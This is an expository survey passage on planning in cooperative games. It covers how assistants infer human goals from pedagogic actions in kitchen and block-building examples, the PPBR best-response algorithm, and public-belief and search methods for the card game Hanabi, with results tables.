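| Person's first action | Sandwich | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Possible, if both add bread | Impossible, three units are missing |
| Bread | Possible, if one adds bread and the other waits | Possible, if both add a tomato |
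| Tomato | Ruined | Possible, if one adds bread and the other a tomato |
| Meat | Ruined | Ruined |

Doing nothing signals a sandwich because a person who wants soup can't waste a step. Adding a tomato signals soup because it ruins the sandwich. Bread leaves both meals possible, so its meaning depends on the assistant's plan. In one optimal plan, the assistant responds to bread by adding bread, and in another it adds a tomato. A person who wants a sandwich and starts with bread succeeds under only one of these plans, but one who waits succeeds under both. So in this small kitchen, the signals that Malik and colleagues found don't depend on which of the two plans the assistant follows.

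They compared this pair with a literal human and a literal assistant, which interprets actions as those of a literal human. The literal human picks at random among the ingredients that the recipe needs, so they choose bread with probability 1/2 if they want the sandwich and 1/3 if they want the soup. Starting from even odds, an assistant that sees bread assigns probability 0.6 to the sandwich. If it then adds more bread, a person who wanted soup can no longer get it. With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the literal pair failed up to half the time, while the optimal pair always prepared the right meal.

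Waiting can also signal a meal other than a sandwich. In the kitchen that Fisac and colleagues used a year earlier, the possible meals were soup and salad, and only the salad needed spinach. The assistant initially believed that the person wanted salad. The person wanted soup and waited at a moment when someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes the person acts pedagogically, concluded that the person wanted soup. The literal assistant saw the same actions and got the meal wrong.

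### Models of imperfect people

The 2016 reduction assumes that the person always chooses the best action. Fisac and colleagues replaced this with a model from psychology, often called Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually choose well and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

$$\pi^H(a^H\mid s,b,\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,b,a^H;\theta)\big).$$

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they choose the best action. (In their version the person also sees the assistant's next action before choosing, so Q depends on that too.)

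This makes planning circular, because the assistant's belief update depends on the person's choice probabilities, which depend on the Q-values, which depend on the assistant's next belief. At every step, Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the Q-values and the belief update are consistent, and they note that there may be more than one. They solved games with four recipes, and the table gives the probability of cooking the right meal.

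| Person | Literal pair | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Teaching hardly helps when people choose almost at random, because their actions carry little information whatever they intend. A fairly reliable teacher (β = 5) does better than a perfectly rational person who doesn't teach. In all these cases the assistant had the right model of the person, and a later section covers what happens when it doesn't.

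The modified Bellman update avoids the circularity, because a fixed plan determines the Q-values without any reference to the belief. To allow for imperfect people, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over the person's likely actions:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=\sum_{a^H}\pi^H\big(a^H\mid Q_\sigma(s,\cdot\,;\theta)\big)\;Q_\sigma(s,a^H;\theta).$$

Any rule that turns Q-values into choice probabilities can model the person. Examples are Boltzmann rationality and taking the best action except for an occasional random one. The person still responds to how the assistant will interpret them, because the Q-values include the effects of the assistant's replies.

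The proof of optimality relies on the maximum, however, and doesn't automatically extend to the average. Suppose β is 5 and the person has two actions, a good one worth 1 and a mistake worth 0. They make the mistake 0.7 per cent of the time, and the team earns 0.993 on average. If a better reply from the assistant raised the value of the mistake to 0.5, the person would make it 7.6 per cent of the time, and the average would fall to 0.962. A better reply can therefore make the whole plan worse. Value iteration saves work by discarding later plans that are worse for every goal, so with imperfect people it could discard one that the best overall plan requires. The update still computes the value of any given plan correctly.

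### The size of the games solved by 2018

Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration with both updates in the kitchen with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

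With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard method. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes. The running times are consistent with the number of two-step plans given earlier. Going from two recipes to three multiplies the number of coordinator plans by 81, and the standard method took 89 times as long. The assistant alone has 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans however many recipes there are, so extra recipes only make each plan a little slower to evaluate.

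Extra ingredients are a more serious problem because they give both players more actions. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours. The modified method took five seconds, compared with a fraction of a second for two ingredients. The assistant's plan needs a separate continuation for each human action, so the number of human actions appears in the exponent of the number of possible plans. If each player has four actions, the assistant has 1,024 possible two-step plans and more than four trillion three-step plans, before any are discarded.

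For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the modified update into two approximate algorithms. One of these, point-based value iteration, computes plans only for a sample of beliefs, and its error shrinks as the sample gets denser. With an hour per game and a fixed number of recipes, both the standard and modified updates reached the maximum value of 0.9025 for three and four ingredients. The modified update also reached the maximum for five, six and seven ingredients, while the standard update scored 0 for five.

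The other algorithm, POMCP, is a tree search like the one Zhang and colleagues used. The modified version keeps a running estimate, for each goal, of how well each human action has done, and the simulated person uses these estimates to choose actions. With two recipes, six or seven ingredients and 30,000 simulations, only the modified version solved the game. Standard POMCP did poorly with more than four ingredients. FV-POMCP, a variant designed for teams whose members see each other's actions, did better than standard POMCP but gave erratic results. The gap was smaller with four recipes and four ingredients. The modified version averaged 0.63, FV-POMCP 0.51 and standard POMCP 0.43, with spreads of 0.12 to 0.22.

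Another test was a game in which a scientist and a Mars rover take turns driving to collect rocks on a 5 × 5 grid, and only the scientist knows what each type of rock is worth. When the rover could move up to two squares per turn, which gave it 13 possible actions, the other two methods ran out of memory, but the modified method found the optimal policy within two hours.

One of the solved games had about $10^{10}$ states, but this number overstates the scale of the results. The states describe the visible world, and the reported kitchens had at most six recipes or seven ingredients. The time horizon was also short. Malik and colleagues limited the kitchen games for a small pilot study with people to two steps, because for longer games they had only POMCP, with no guarantee that its solutions were optimal.

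The modified update makes the human's side of the problem easy, leaving most of the difficulty in choosing the assistant's plan. This choice is the source of the 63 per cent limit that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for repeated games, and the limit already applies to a single round. In their construction, the human's action serves only as a signal. Each assistant action satisfies some of the possible goals, and all goals are equally likely. If the human has five signals, the assistant can use at most five different actions, so the best plan uses the five that together satisfy the most goals. Once the assistant has assigned an action to each signal, the human only has to send a signal whose action satisfies their goal. But choosing the five actions is an instance of the maximum coverage problem. When the number of signals can grow with the game, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat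 the limit unless P = NP.

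## Assistance games that one round of best responses solves

With the modified Bellman update, the planner still has to search over the assistant's plans. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described a class of games in which the assistant can skip this search. The two players start from a literal assistant, reason about each other for one round, and arrive at an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. Lazarski (2026) had presented the idea three months earlier in *One Step to Alignment*, a senior thesis at Princeton.

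### Four levels of reasoning

In this version of the game, the human acts first at each step and the assistant replies. The method uses four imagined players, and each after the first reasons about the one before. The R in their names stands for robot.

H0 is a literal human who works alone. They judge an action by $Q^{H0}$, the reward they could earn by finishing the task without help, and choose by the Boltzmann rule from the previous section, with reliability $\beta^H$.

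R1 is a literal assistant. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule as if the human were H0, then values each reply as if it would learn the goal immediately afterward. For each θ, the value of a reply, $Q^O$, is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the oracle value $V^O$, which is what the team could earn from the next state if both players knew θ. R1 averages $Q^O$ over its belief and also chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with its own reliability $\beta^R$.

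H2 is a pedagogic human who expects to work with R1. They judge an action by the average of $Q^O$ over R1's likely replies.

R3 is a pragmatic assistant that updates its belief as if the human were H2 and gives the best response under that belief. R3 would work with a real person, while the other three exist only in its calculations.

### The ceiling on literal inference

Suppose that one action is best for both of two goals when H0 works alone. The first goal has prior probability $b$ and $k$ equally good best actions, and the second has $m$. As H0 becomes perfectly rational, they choose evenly among the best actions, so the shared action has probability $1/k$ under the first goal and $1/m$ under the second. Bayes' rule then gives R1's belief in the first goal:

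$$\frac{b/k}{b/k+(1-b)/m}=\frac{m\,b}{m\,b+k\,(1-b)}.$$

This is below 1 whenever the assistant started with any doubt. The action multiplies the odds on the first goal by $m/k$, so R1 learns nothing if both goals have the same number of best actions.

In the building game from an earlier section, structure X needs both new blocks at the side, and L needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants X must start at the side ($k=1$), and someone who wants L can start with either ($m=2$), so the ceiling is

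$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b=0.3$, a block at the side raises the odds on X from 3:7 to 6:7, which is a belief of 0.46, so R1 still builds L. If the person puts the block on top, X is impossible and R1 also builds L. A person who wants X therefore can't get it, however rational they are. A less rational person does worse, because they sometimes choose the top even when they want X, which makes a block at the side weaker evidence for X. The same is true for every prior below 1/3.

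Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant "short-term incorrigible", meaning that the person cannot correct it in time. The ceiling applies to a single action, so in a longer task a second choice of the same kind would double the odds again, to 12:7, and raise the belief to 0.63, but the building game ends before the person can make that second choice.

### How the next two levels get past it

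In the paper's version of the game, each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each misplaced block loses 1. Take $b=0.3$ and $\beta^R=1$, and let R1 treat H0 as perfectly rational. After a block at the side, R1 values a second one there at 0.92 and a block on top at 1.08. These are so close that it adds to the side 46 per cent of the time. After a block on top, it is certain of L and adds to the side 88 per cent of the time. H2 therefore expects the following scores:

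| Person wants | First block at the side | First block on top |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.08 | 1.76 |

H2 starts at the side when the goal is X and on top when it is L. R3 accounts for this, so when H2 is perfectly rational, R3 treats a block at the side as proof that the goal is X. The team earns the full 2 points for either goal. The coordinator found the same convention by comparing all four prescriptions.

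The example depends on R1 making mistakes. At $b=0.3$, an R1 that always gave its best reply would build L whatever the person did. Either first move would then score 0 for someone who wanted X and 2 for someone who wanted L, so the person would have no reason to prefer one move, and R3 would have nothing to interpret. An R1 that sometimes errs makes fewer mistakes when its evidence is clear, so a person who wants L prefers the clearer move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that the signal may vanish with a deterministic R1. For priors below 1/3, they let both players approach perfect rationality but require the human's reliability to grow fast enough to exploit the shrinking difference. Above 1/3 the game doesn't need this limit, because even a deterministic R1 responds to a block at the side by building X.

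### When one step is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable, in a given state and at a given belief, if it meets two conditions. First, the actions H2 finds best for each goal are not best for any other goal, so they signal which goal it is. Second, after any of these actions, an assistant that knew the goal could still help the team earn as much as it could have earned from the given state with the goal known all along.

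They prove that, in the limit of perfect rationality, H2 and R3 are then an optimal pair for the full game, however long it lasts. The human's first action identifies the goal, so R3's belief in that goal goes to 1. From then on, both players know θ and can act as the oracle team would. Because signaling the goal did not reduce their reward, they earn the oracle value $V^O(s;\theta)$ for every goal. No pair of policies can earn more than a team that knew the goal from the start, so this pair is optimal. It is also an equilibrium, since neither player can earn more by changing policy alone.

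QMDP is an old approximation for POMDPs that plans as if all uncertainty will end after the next step. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, used it for a robot arm that helps a person spear a bite of food. The robot didn't know which bite the person wanted, so it turned the fork and moved towards all of them. Another method, which waited until it was confident of the goal, helped only 31 per cent of the time. QMDP works well when information is easy to get. But a planner that uses it has no reason to give up reward for information, because it assumes the uncertainty will end whatever it does. In an action-separable game that assumption is true, so the approximation becomes exact.

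### The algorithm and its test

The algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response (PPBR), computes R1's belief and replies for each human action, then H2's best actions for each goal. It checks that no action belongs to two goals and that every signal is free. If both checks succeed, it returns the list of signals for each goal. Otherwise it reports that the game is not separable and returns no policy.

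The running time is proportional to $|\Theta|\cdot|A^H|\cdot|A^R|$. With twenty goals and twenty actions on each side, that is 8,000 evaluations. This excludes computing the oracle values, which requires solving the task once for every goal, with the goal known. Those are ordinary planning problems with nothing hidden, but they can still take a lot of computation if the world has many states.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested PPBR on the building game, starting with two blocks in place. No people took part. They computed the beliefs of R1 and R3 after a block at the side, for priors between 0 and 1 and a range of values of $\beta^H$, mostly with $\beta^R=1$. R1's belief levelled off at $2b/(1+b)$, and R3's approached 1. Their formulas show how fast it does so:

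| Prior for X | R1's ceiling | R3, $\beta^H=5$ | R3, $\beta^H=20$ | R3, $\beta^H=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.93 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.86 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend pragmatic assistants against earlier doubts about their usefulness. They argue that such assistants respond more readily to what people do, and they describe R3 as corrigible from any initial belief. This is true in the limit, but with a prior of 0.01, R3 will build X only if the person's $\beta^H$ is at least roughly 250. A person with $\beta^H=5$ rarely picks the worse of two actions that differ by a whole point, but the signal depends on much smaller differences. At a prior of 0.1, someone who wants L expects to lose only 0.2 points by starting at the side, so at $\beta^H=5$ they do it 27 per cent of the time. R3 has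 to allow for these people when it sees a block at the side.

A better convention exists at the same level of noise. If the assistant always took a block at the side to mean X, a person who wanted L would lose 2 points by starting there, and at $\beta^H=5$ would start there about once in 22,000 games. Each player's policy would then support the other's, as in the fixed points that Fisac and colleagues computed. One round of reasoning from R1 doesn't reach this convention, because H2 responds to an assistant that mostly ignores the signal.

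### Do people act like H2?

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested a similar model of teaching, in which a demonstrator anticipates an observer who takes the demonstration literally. They analysed data from 59 people who moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was and earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did. For two of the goals, people who were showing ended an average of 1.82 out of three trials per goal with the more revealing approach, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. In a second experiment, people who were showing which coloured tiles were safe walked over several safe colours and looped between them, while the others took efficient routes.

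This is good evidence that people can produce H2's kind of signal, but Ho and colleagues asked people to teach and paid them for it, whereas H2 has to signal unprompted while trying to finish a task. Even the people who were teaching chose the revealing approach only about 60 per cent of the time.

Research on language games suggests that people differ in how far they reason about each other. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, found that a model with a mix of reasoning depths predicted their data better than one that treated everyone alike, especially for listeners. In the experiments in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, speakers tended to choose informative words, but listeners rarely seemed to assume that speakers had done so. This suits an assistance game fairly well, because the person is the speaker and a designer can program the assistant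 to do the listener's reasoning. But R3 treats everyone as H2, and some people may be closer to H0.

### Games outside the class

A game violates the second condition if the person has to give up immediate reward to send a signal. In the paperclip game, a person with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 on their own turn to tell the assistant that they were almost indifferent. The signal led to a gain much larger than 0.02, but PPBR would reject the game even if θ had only a few possible values.

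PPBR fails on perfectly symmetrical games for a different reason. In the two-button game from the previous section, either button could stand for either object. H0 favors neither button, so a press gives R1 no information, and R1 responds to both in the same way. H2 then favors neither button either, and PPBR finds no signals, although two perfect conventions exist. PPBR needs some difference between the actions that already exists when people act alone. When it finds one, a human and an assistant who start from the same H0 and make the same calculations will reach the same convention without agreeing on it beforehand. This solves part of the coordination problem, but not for the games in which conventions are most arbitrary.

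A game is also outside the class if it has more goals than human actions, because the goals can't all have separate signals. This excludes the hard cases that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues constructed for their 63 per cent limit, where the person can signal without harming the task but has too few signals. A game can miss the class by a single action and still have a good solution. For example, with ten equally likely goals, nine signals and an assistant that has to name the goal, the team can succeed 90 per cent of the time by giving up on one goal, but PPBR returns nothing. Adding human actions doesn't help if using them as signals would spoil the task.

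Several steps could make up for a shortage of actions, as two actions can distinguish eight goals over three steps. But the assistant has to act during those steps, so it must plan for beliefs that are still uncertain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this situation, in which one action is best for more than one goal, split leverage, and leave it for future work. Even their building game isn't separable at the start. The first block looks the same whichever structure the person wants, and the game becomes separable only once two blocks are in place. The delay does no harm in this game because the assistant's first block fits both structures.

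PPBR therefore avoids planning over beliefs only where one human action leaves no uncertainty to plan for. It could still be useful inside a larger search. When a planner reaches a state and belief that pass the two checks, the optimal value from there is the average of $V^O(s;\theta)$ over the belief, so the planner can stop searching that branch. How much search this saves would depend on how soon branches reach such states. If the person reveals a complicated goal a little at a time, that may not happen until near the end of the task.

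## Public beliefs in the card game Hanabi

When no single action reveals what a player privately knows, the team has to plan with a public belief that stays uncertain for many turns. Much of the research on planning this way at scale uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so players see their partner's hand but never their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, a player names one colour or one rank and points out all the matching cards in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight hint tokens, and discarding a card gets a token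 back. The game ends early if the team makes three illegal plays.

Eight tokens are too few to describe every card, so players need hints that convey more than their literal content. If a player spends a token to point out a single red card, the partner may infer that the card is ready to play, although the hint only gives its colour. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two kinds of information. The literal content would be true even if the player had hinted at random, while the rest comes from the player's choice of this action over the others. Starting with a tomato in the kitchen has a similar double role. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark for AI, notes that players have no separate communication channel and must communicate through their moves.

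A coordinator has far more to handle in Hanabi than in the assistance games in the previous sections. Each player's private information is the partner's hand. With 25 kinds of card and five places, a hand has nearly 10 million possibilities, and the pair of hands at the start has about $6.2\times10^{13}$. A player can play or discard any of five cards, or hint at any of five colours or five ranks, which gives up to 20 actions. A prescription assigns one of these actions to every hand the player might see, so the number of possible prescriptions for a single turn has about 13 million digits.

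### How the Bayesian Action Decoder works

Foerster and colleagues based the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) on the theorem of Nayyar and colleagues. They turn Hanabi into what they call a public belief Markov decision process. Its state consists of the visible cards and tokens and the public belief about both hands, and its actions are prescriptions for the player whose turn it is. The belief update is the same as in the building game, with hands in place of goals, and the method is exact up to this point.

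BAD's first approximation is a factorised policy for choosing a prescription. A neural network takes the public state and one possible hand, and outputs a probability for each of the 20 actions. BAD then samples a prescription by drawing an action separately for each hand. The players never have to write out the whole prescription, because they can compute its entry for any hand when they need it.

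Both players must use the same prescription, so they share a random seed before the game. Suppose a player could be looking at either of two hands. Early in training, the player flips a coin for each hand to choose between two hints. Without the seed, the partner learns nothing about the hand from the hint, because both hands lead to it equally often. With the seed, the partner knows how both coins landed, and the hint identifies the hand whenever they landed differently, which happens half the time. The seed resolves a conflict described by Foerster and colleagues, which is that learning requires trying actions at random but communication requires predictable actions.

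A factorised policy can still represent any prescription, since the network can give a probability of 1 to any chosen action for each hand. But a new convention often helps only if the actions for several hands change together, so training by small steps may not find it. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* points out that gradient ascent on a factorised policy guarantees only a local optimum.

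BAD also approximates the public belief, because storing a probability for each of the $6.2\times10^{13}$ pairs of hands would be impractical. It keeps a separate distribution for each card:

$$\mathcal{B}(\text{hands})\;\approx\;\prod_{i=1}^{10}\mathcal{B}_i(c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the card in place $i$. Ten places and 25 kinds of card require only 250 probabilities, but the connections between cards are lost. For example, there is only one red 5. If the players know that it is in one of two places, with equal odds, the factorised belief gives it a probability of 1/2 in each. Multiplying these implies a 25 per cent chance that it is in both places and a 25 per cent chance that it is in neither.

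To learn from an action, BAD samples hands from the public belief, 3,000 at a time in training and 20,000 in the final tests. For each place $i$ and kind of card $c$, it keeps a running likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_i(c)\;\leftarrow\;\mathcal{L}_i(c)\times\frac{\text{sampled hands with } c \text{ in place } i \text{ that lead to the observed action}}{\text{sampled hands with } c \text{ in place } i}.$$

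Suppose 600 of the samples have a red 1 as the newest card, and the prescription gives the observed hint for 480 of them. The likelihood of a red 1 in that position is then multiplied by 0.8. If the same fraction for a blue 4 is 0.05, the hint raises the odds of a red 1 against a blue 4 by a factor of 16. Applying Bayes' rule to every possible pair of hands would give an exact update. Sampling adds random error, and multiplying the evidence from successive turns card by card adds a further approximation.

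The separate distributions may also contradict the deck, so BAD repairs them by repeating

$$\mathcal{B}_i(c)\;\propto\;\Big(N(c)-\sum_{j\ne i}\mathcal{B}_j(c)\Big)\,H_i(c)\,\mathcal{L}_i(c).$$

Here $N(c)$ is the number of copies of card $c$ not yet on the table, and $H_i(c)$ is 1 if the hints allow $c$ in place $i$ and 0 if they don't. The sum is the expected number of copies in the other places. For instance, if the red 5 is certainly in one place, no copies remain for the others, and its probability there falls to 0. Foerster and colleagues ran 100 rounds of this repair during training. It makes the probabilities for single cards more consistent with the deck, but it can't restore the dependence between two places that might each hold the red 5. BAD therefore still samples some impossible hands, which it discards.

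Finally, BAD mixes in 1 per cent of a belief based only on hints and card counts. This keeps the method stable, because every possible card retains some probability even if the samples happen to make it look unlikely.

### What BAD achieved

Foerster and colleagues first tested an exact version of BAD on a small matrix game. Each player holds one of two cards. The first player chooses one of three actions, and the second player sees that choice before also choosing one of three. The players can earn the highest reward only if the first player's action reveals that player's card. BAD clearly outperformed an ordinary policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its reward. Training BAD on the whole prescription, including the actions for cards the player didn't hold, improved its results only slightly.

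They then tested the approximate version on 100,000 games of two-player Hanabi. The score is for self-play, in which a program plays with a copy of itself from the same training run.

| Program | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| FireFlower, a program with hand-written rules | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent network with a basic belief from hints and card counts | 23.62 | 36.5% |
| The same network with the repaired version of that belief | 23.92 | 47.5% |
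| BAD | 24.17 | 58.6% |

BAD averaged 24.174 points under scoring that lets a team keep its points after a third illegal play. A strict reading of the rules gives the team 0 in that case. Foerster and colleagues didn't train BAD for the strict rule, but it scores 23.917 under it, which still beats FireFlower's 22.56.

Foerster and colleagues found that a belief that included evidence from the players' choices left about 40 per cent less uncertainty about the cards than one based only on hints and card counting. They measured uncertainty by cross-entropy, which is lower when a belief gives more probability to the cards the players hold.

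By one convention, a "red" or "yellow" hint generally means that the partner's newest card is ready to play, whatever its colour. The partner played that card next after more than 80 per cent of these hints. The convention saves tokens because players usually know least about their newest card. All of the best agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours this way. After a "white" or "blue" hint, the partner discarded the newest card more than a quarter of the time.

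David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, examined some of the games and found that what a player didn't do also carried information. BAD normally discards its newest card, and its partner almost always gives a warning if that card is a 5 or the last copy of something useful. If the partner does anything else, BAD infers that the card is safe to lose. Wu also found mistakes near the end of games. In one game, both players knew what to play, but one gave a hint that made the partner's belief less accurate, and the partner threw away a useful 4.

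BAD showed that prescriptions and public beliefs could work in a game of this size, but later programs scored higher without them. Hengyuan Hu and Jakob Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), published in 2020, doesn't plan with a public belief and scored 24.08 under the strict rule. By 2021, an ordinary recurrent network with longer training had reached 24.42. Networks can evidently learn good conventions while representing beliefs only implicitly. Explicit beliefs have been more useful for search, in which a program simulates possible continuations before each move.

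### Exact solutions to smaller games

*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* uses six tiny games to examine what BAD loses by approximating. One has the same format as BAD's matrix game. In that game, a safe pair of actions earns 8 whatever the cards are. Two other first actions can earn 10, but only if the second player can infer the first player's card from them. If the first player uses either action regardless of the card, the team can earn only 5 on average. Two players who change their policies separately can therefore get stuck at 8. BAD's approximations prevent it from solving this game. Q-learning, a standard learning method, solved all six games with exact public beliefs, while none of five other methods solved more than four.

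The same work introduced cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI) to solve somewhat larger games. At each public belief, CAPI takes 10,000 sets of prescriptions from a factorised policy like BAD's. For each set, it calculates the exact expected reward and every public belief that could follow. A neural network estimates the value of these later beliefs. CAPI chooses the set with the highest total of expected reward and estimated later value, then trains the policy to favour that set and the network to predict that total.

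In one test game, Trade Comm, each player privately receives one of 12 items and sends one of 12 messages. Each then picks one of 144 possible trades, and the team scores 1 only if both ask for the right exchange. A team that doesn't communicate can succeed only once in 144 games. CAPI found an optimal solution in 30 of 32 runs after 2,000 episodes. The other five methods never found one, even with up to 100 million episodes.

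CAPI evaluates each prescription as a whole, which helps to explain the difference. The first player has $12^{12}$, or about 9 trillion, possible prescriptions for the message, and only one in 18,600 gives every item its own message. But a random sample of 10,000 has about a 42 per cent chance of including at least one such prescription, and CAPI can identify its value. A method that changes the message for one item at a time has to find a code gradually, while the partner's interpretation is also changing.

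CAPI also solved a simplified version of bridge in 18 of 32 runs, and the other methods again never solved it. This game has more than 50,000 states, which is large for research on exact solutions but tiny compared with Hanabi. The input to CAPI's network has an entry for each thing a player might privately know, and the number of entries generally grows exponentially with the length of the game. CAPI also follows every possible public outcome during training.

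During play, every player needs an identical copy of CAPI's coordinator, including its networks and the candidate prescriptions it considers.

### Search with exact beliefs

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, took a different approach for games as large as Hanabi. Their method, SPARTA, starts from a complete policy that the players already share, called the blueprint, and searches for better moves during the game.

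In the simpler version, only one player searches, and the other always follows the blueprint. The searching player keeps an exact belief about their own hand by listing every hand they could hold. When the partner acts, the searching player computes what the blueprint would have done for each hand and removes those that would have led to a different action. To choose a move, the searching player simulates many games for each available action, drawing the hidden cards from the belief and assuming that both players follow the blueprint afterwards. They depart from the blueprint only if another action scores more than 0.05 points higher on average.

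The blueprint and the fact that only one player will depart from it must both be common knowledge. If both players search independently, each interprets the other's moves as blueprint moves, so their beliefs become wrong.

The full version lets both players search, but each must then reproduce the other's search, including its random seed. The searching player uses the partner's hand, which the partner can't see. So the partner has to run the search for every hand it might be holding to find which ones would have led to the observed move. At the start of the game, that could mean nearly 10 million searches for one move.

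Lerer and colleagues reduce the computation by limiting the number of hands. The players also agree on this limit in advance. If there are too many hands, the partner follows the blueprint until later hints and plays have ruled most of them out. For example, a first move might be consistent with 10 million hands when a player makes it, but only 100,000 once the move itself has revealed more information. With a limit of 10,000 hands, players can search on 86 per cent of turns.

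| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, with hand-written rules | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| SAD | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

With SAD as the blueprint, the share of perfect games rose from 56 per cent to 71 per cent when one player searched and to 75.5 per cent when both did. Experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that the best human pairs might manage 60 to 70 per cent when they aim for perfect games. Most of the improvement comes from the first searcher. With SmartBot as the blueprint and a limit of 10,000 hands, adding the second searcher raises the computing time for a game from 2 core-hours to about 90.

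Lerer and colleagues also prove that search can't make a team worse than its blueprint, apart from an error that shrinks with the number of simulations $N$. If a game has at most $T$ moves and $|A|$ actions, and scores vary by at most $\Delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For a Hanabi game with 65 moves, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations per move, the theorem's bound allows a loss of 650 points in a game with a maximum score of 25. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but only the measured scores support using it at practical simulation budgets.

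### Learning the belief

Listing every hand becomes impractical as hands get larger, because each extra card multiplies the number of possibilities by up to 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the list with a neural network that predicts a player's hand from everything the player has observed. It predicts one card at a time:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid\text{history})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1},\text{history}).$$

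The model predicts each card given the earlier ones, so it can represent dependencies between cards that BAD's factorised belief loses. For example, it can learn that if the first card is the red 5, the second isn't. The model trains on games between copies of the blueprint, where the simulator records the true hands.

During play, the searching player samples hands from the network and rejects any that contradict what the player knows. The simulations stop after 16 moves, and the blueprint's value estimate supplies the rest of the score. Hu and colleagues designed the blueprint so that its memory stores only public information, which lets the simulator switch to another possible hand without replaying the whole game.

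They compared this method with SPARTA when only one player searches. The table gives the average score and the time per game.

| Cards per hand | Blueprint | SPARTA | Learned belief search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 s) | 24.48 (47 s) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 s) | 24.76 (42 s) |
| 7 (with four hint tokens) | 23.67 | out of memory | 24.26 (58 s) |

In the standard game, learned belief search gave about 90 per cent of SPARTA's improvement in less than a quarter of the time. With seven cards, SPARTA ran out of memory on a computer with 64 gigabytes. The strongest blueprint scored 24.42 alone, 24.66 with SPARTA and 24.62 with learned belief search.

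Like the simpler version of SPARTA, this method requires the partner to follow a blueprint that both players know. The belief network learned what moves mean from blueprint games, so its predictions are less accurate when the partner searches. When Hu and colleagues let both players search, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. Even a single searcher can reach situations that rarely came up in training. Simulating games to the end scored slightly lower than stopping after 16 moves, although it should give a more accurate value. Hu and colleagues suspect that full simulations lead players into unfamiliar situations more often. The belief network failed completely in 0.1 per cent of the games that used them, about 12 times as often as with shorter simulations. Poor predictions in unfamiliar situations are a drawback for a search method, because some of the best improvements are moves that the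 blueprint seldom tries.

SPARTA and learned belief search evaluate one player's move at a time and assume that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards, so they can't find a new signal that helps only if the partner responds in a new way. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) addressed this by briefly retraining the blueprint network for both players together during the game, using hands drawn from the public belief.

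Fickinger and colleagues' method scored 24.62 in standard Hanabi, where there was little room for improvement. In a harder version with only two hint tokens, it scored 23.76 and got a perfect score in 31 per cent of games, compared with 23.67 and 27 per cent for SPARTA with both players searching. Each move took about three minutes. In principle, every player could repeat the same retraining, because it uses only public information, but in the experiments the researchers ran it once and gave the result to both players.

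### Later work, up to 2026

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues developed a competitive counterpart, ReBeL, in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). ReBeL learns the values of public beliefs in two-player zero-sum games, and it beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Garrido-Merchán notes that Student of Games, a 2023 program, has the same basic design.

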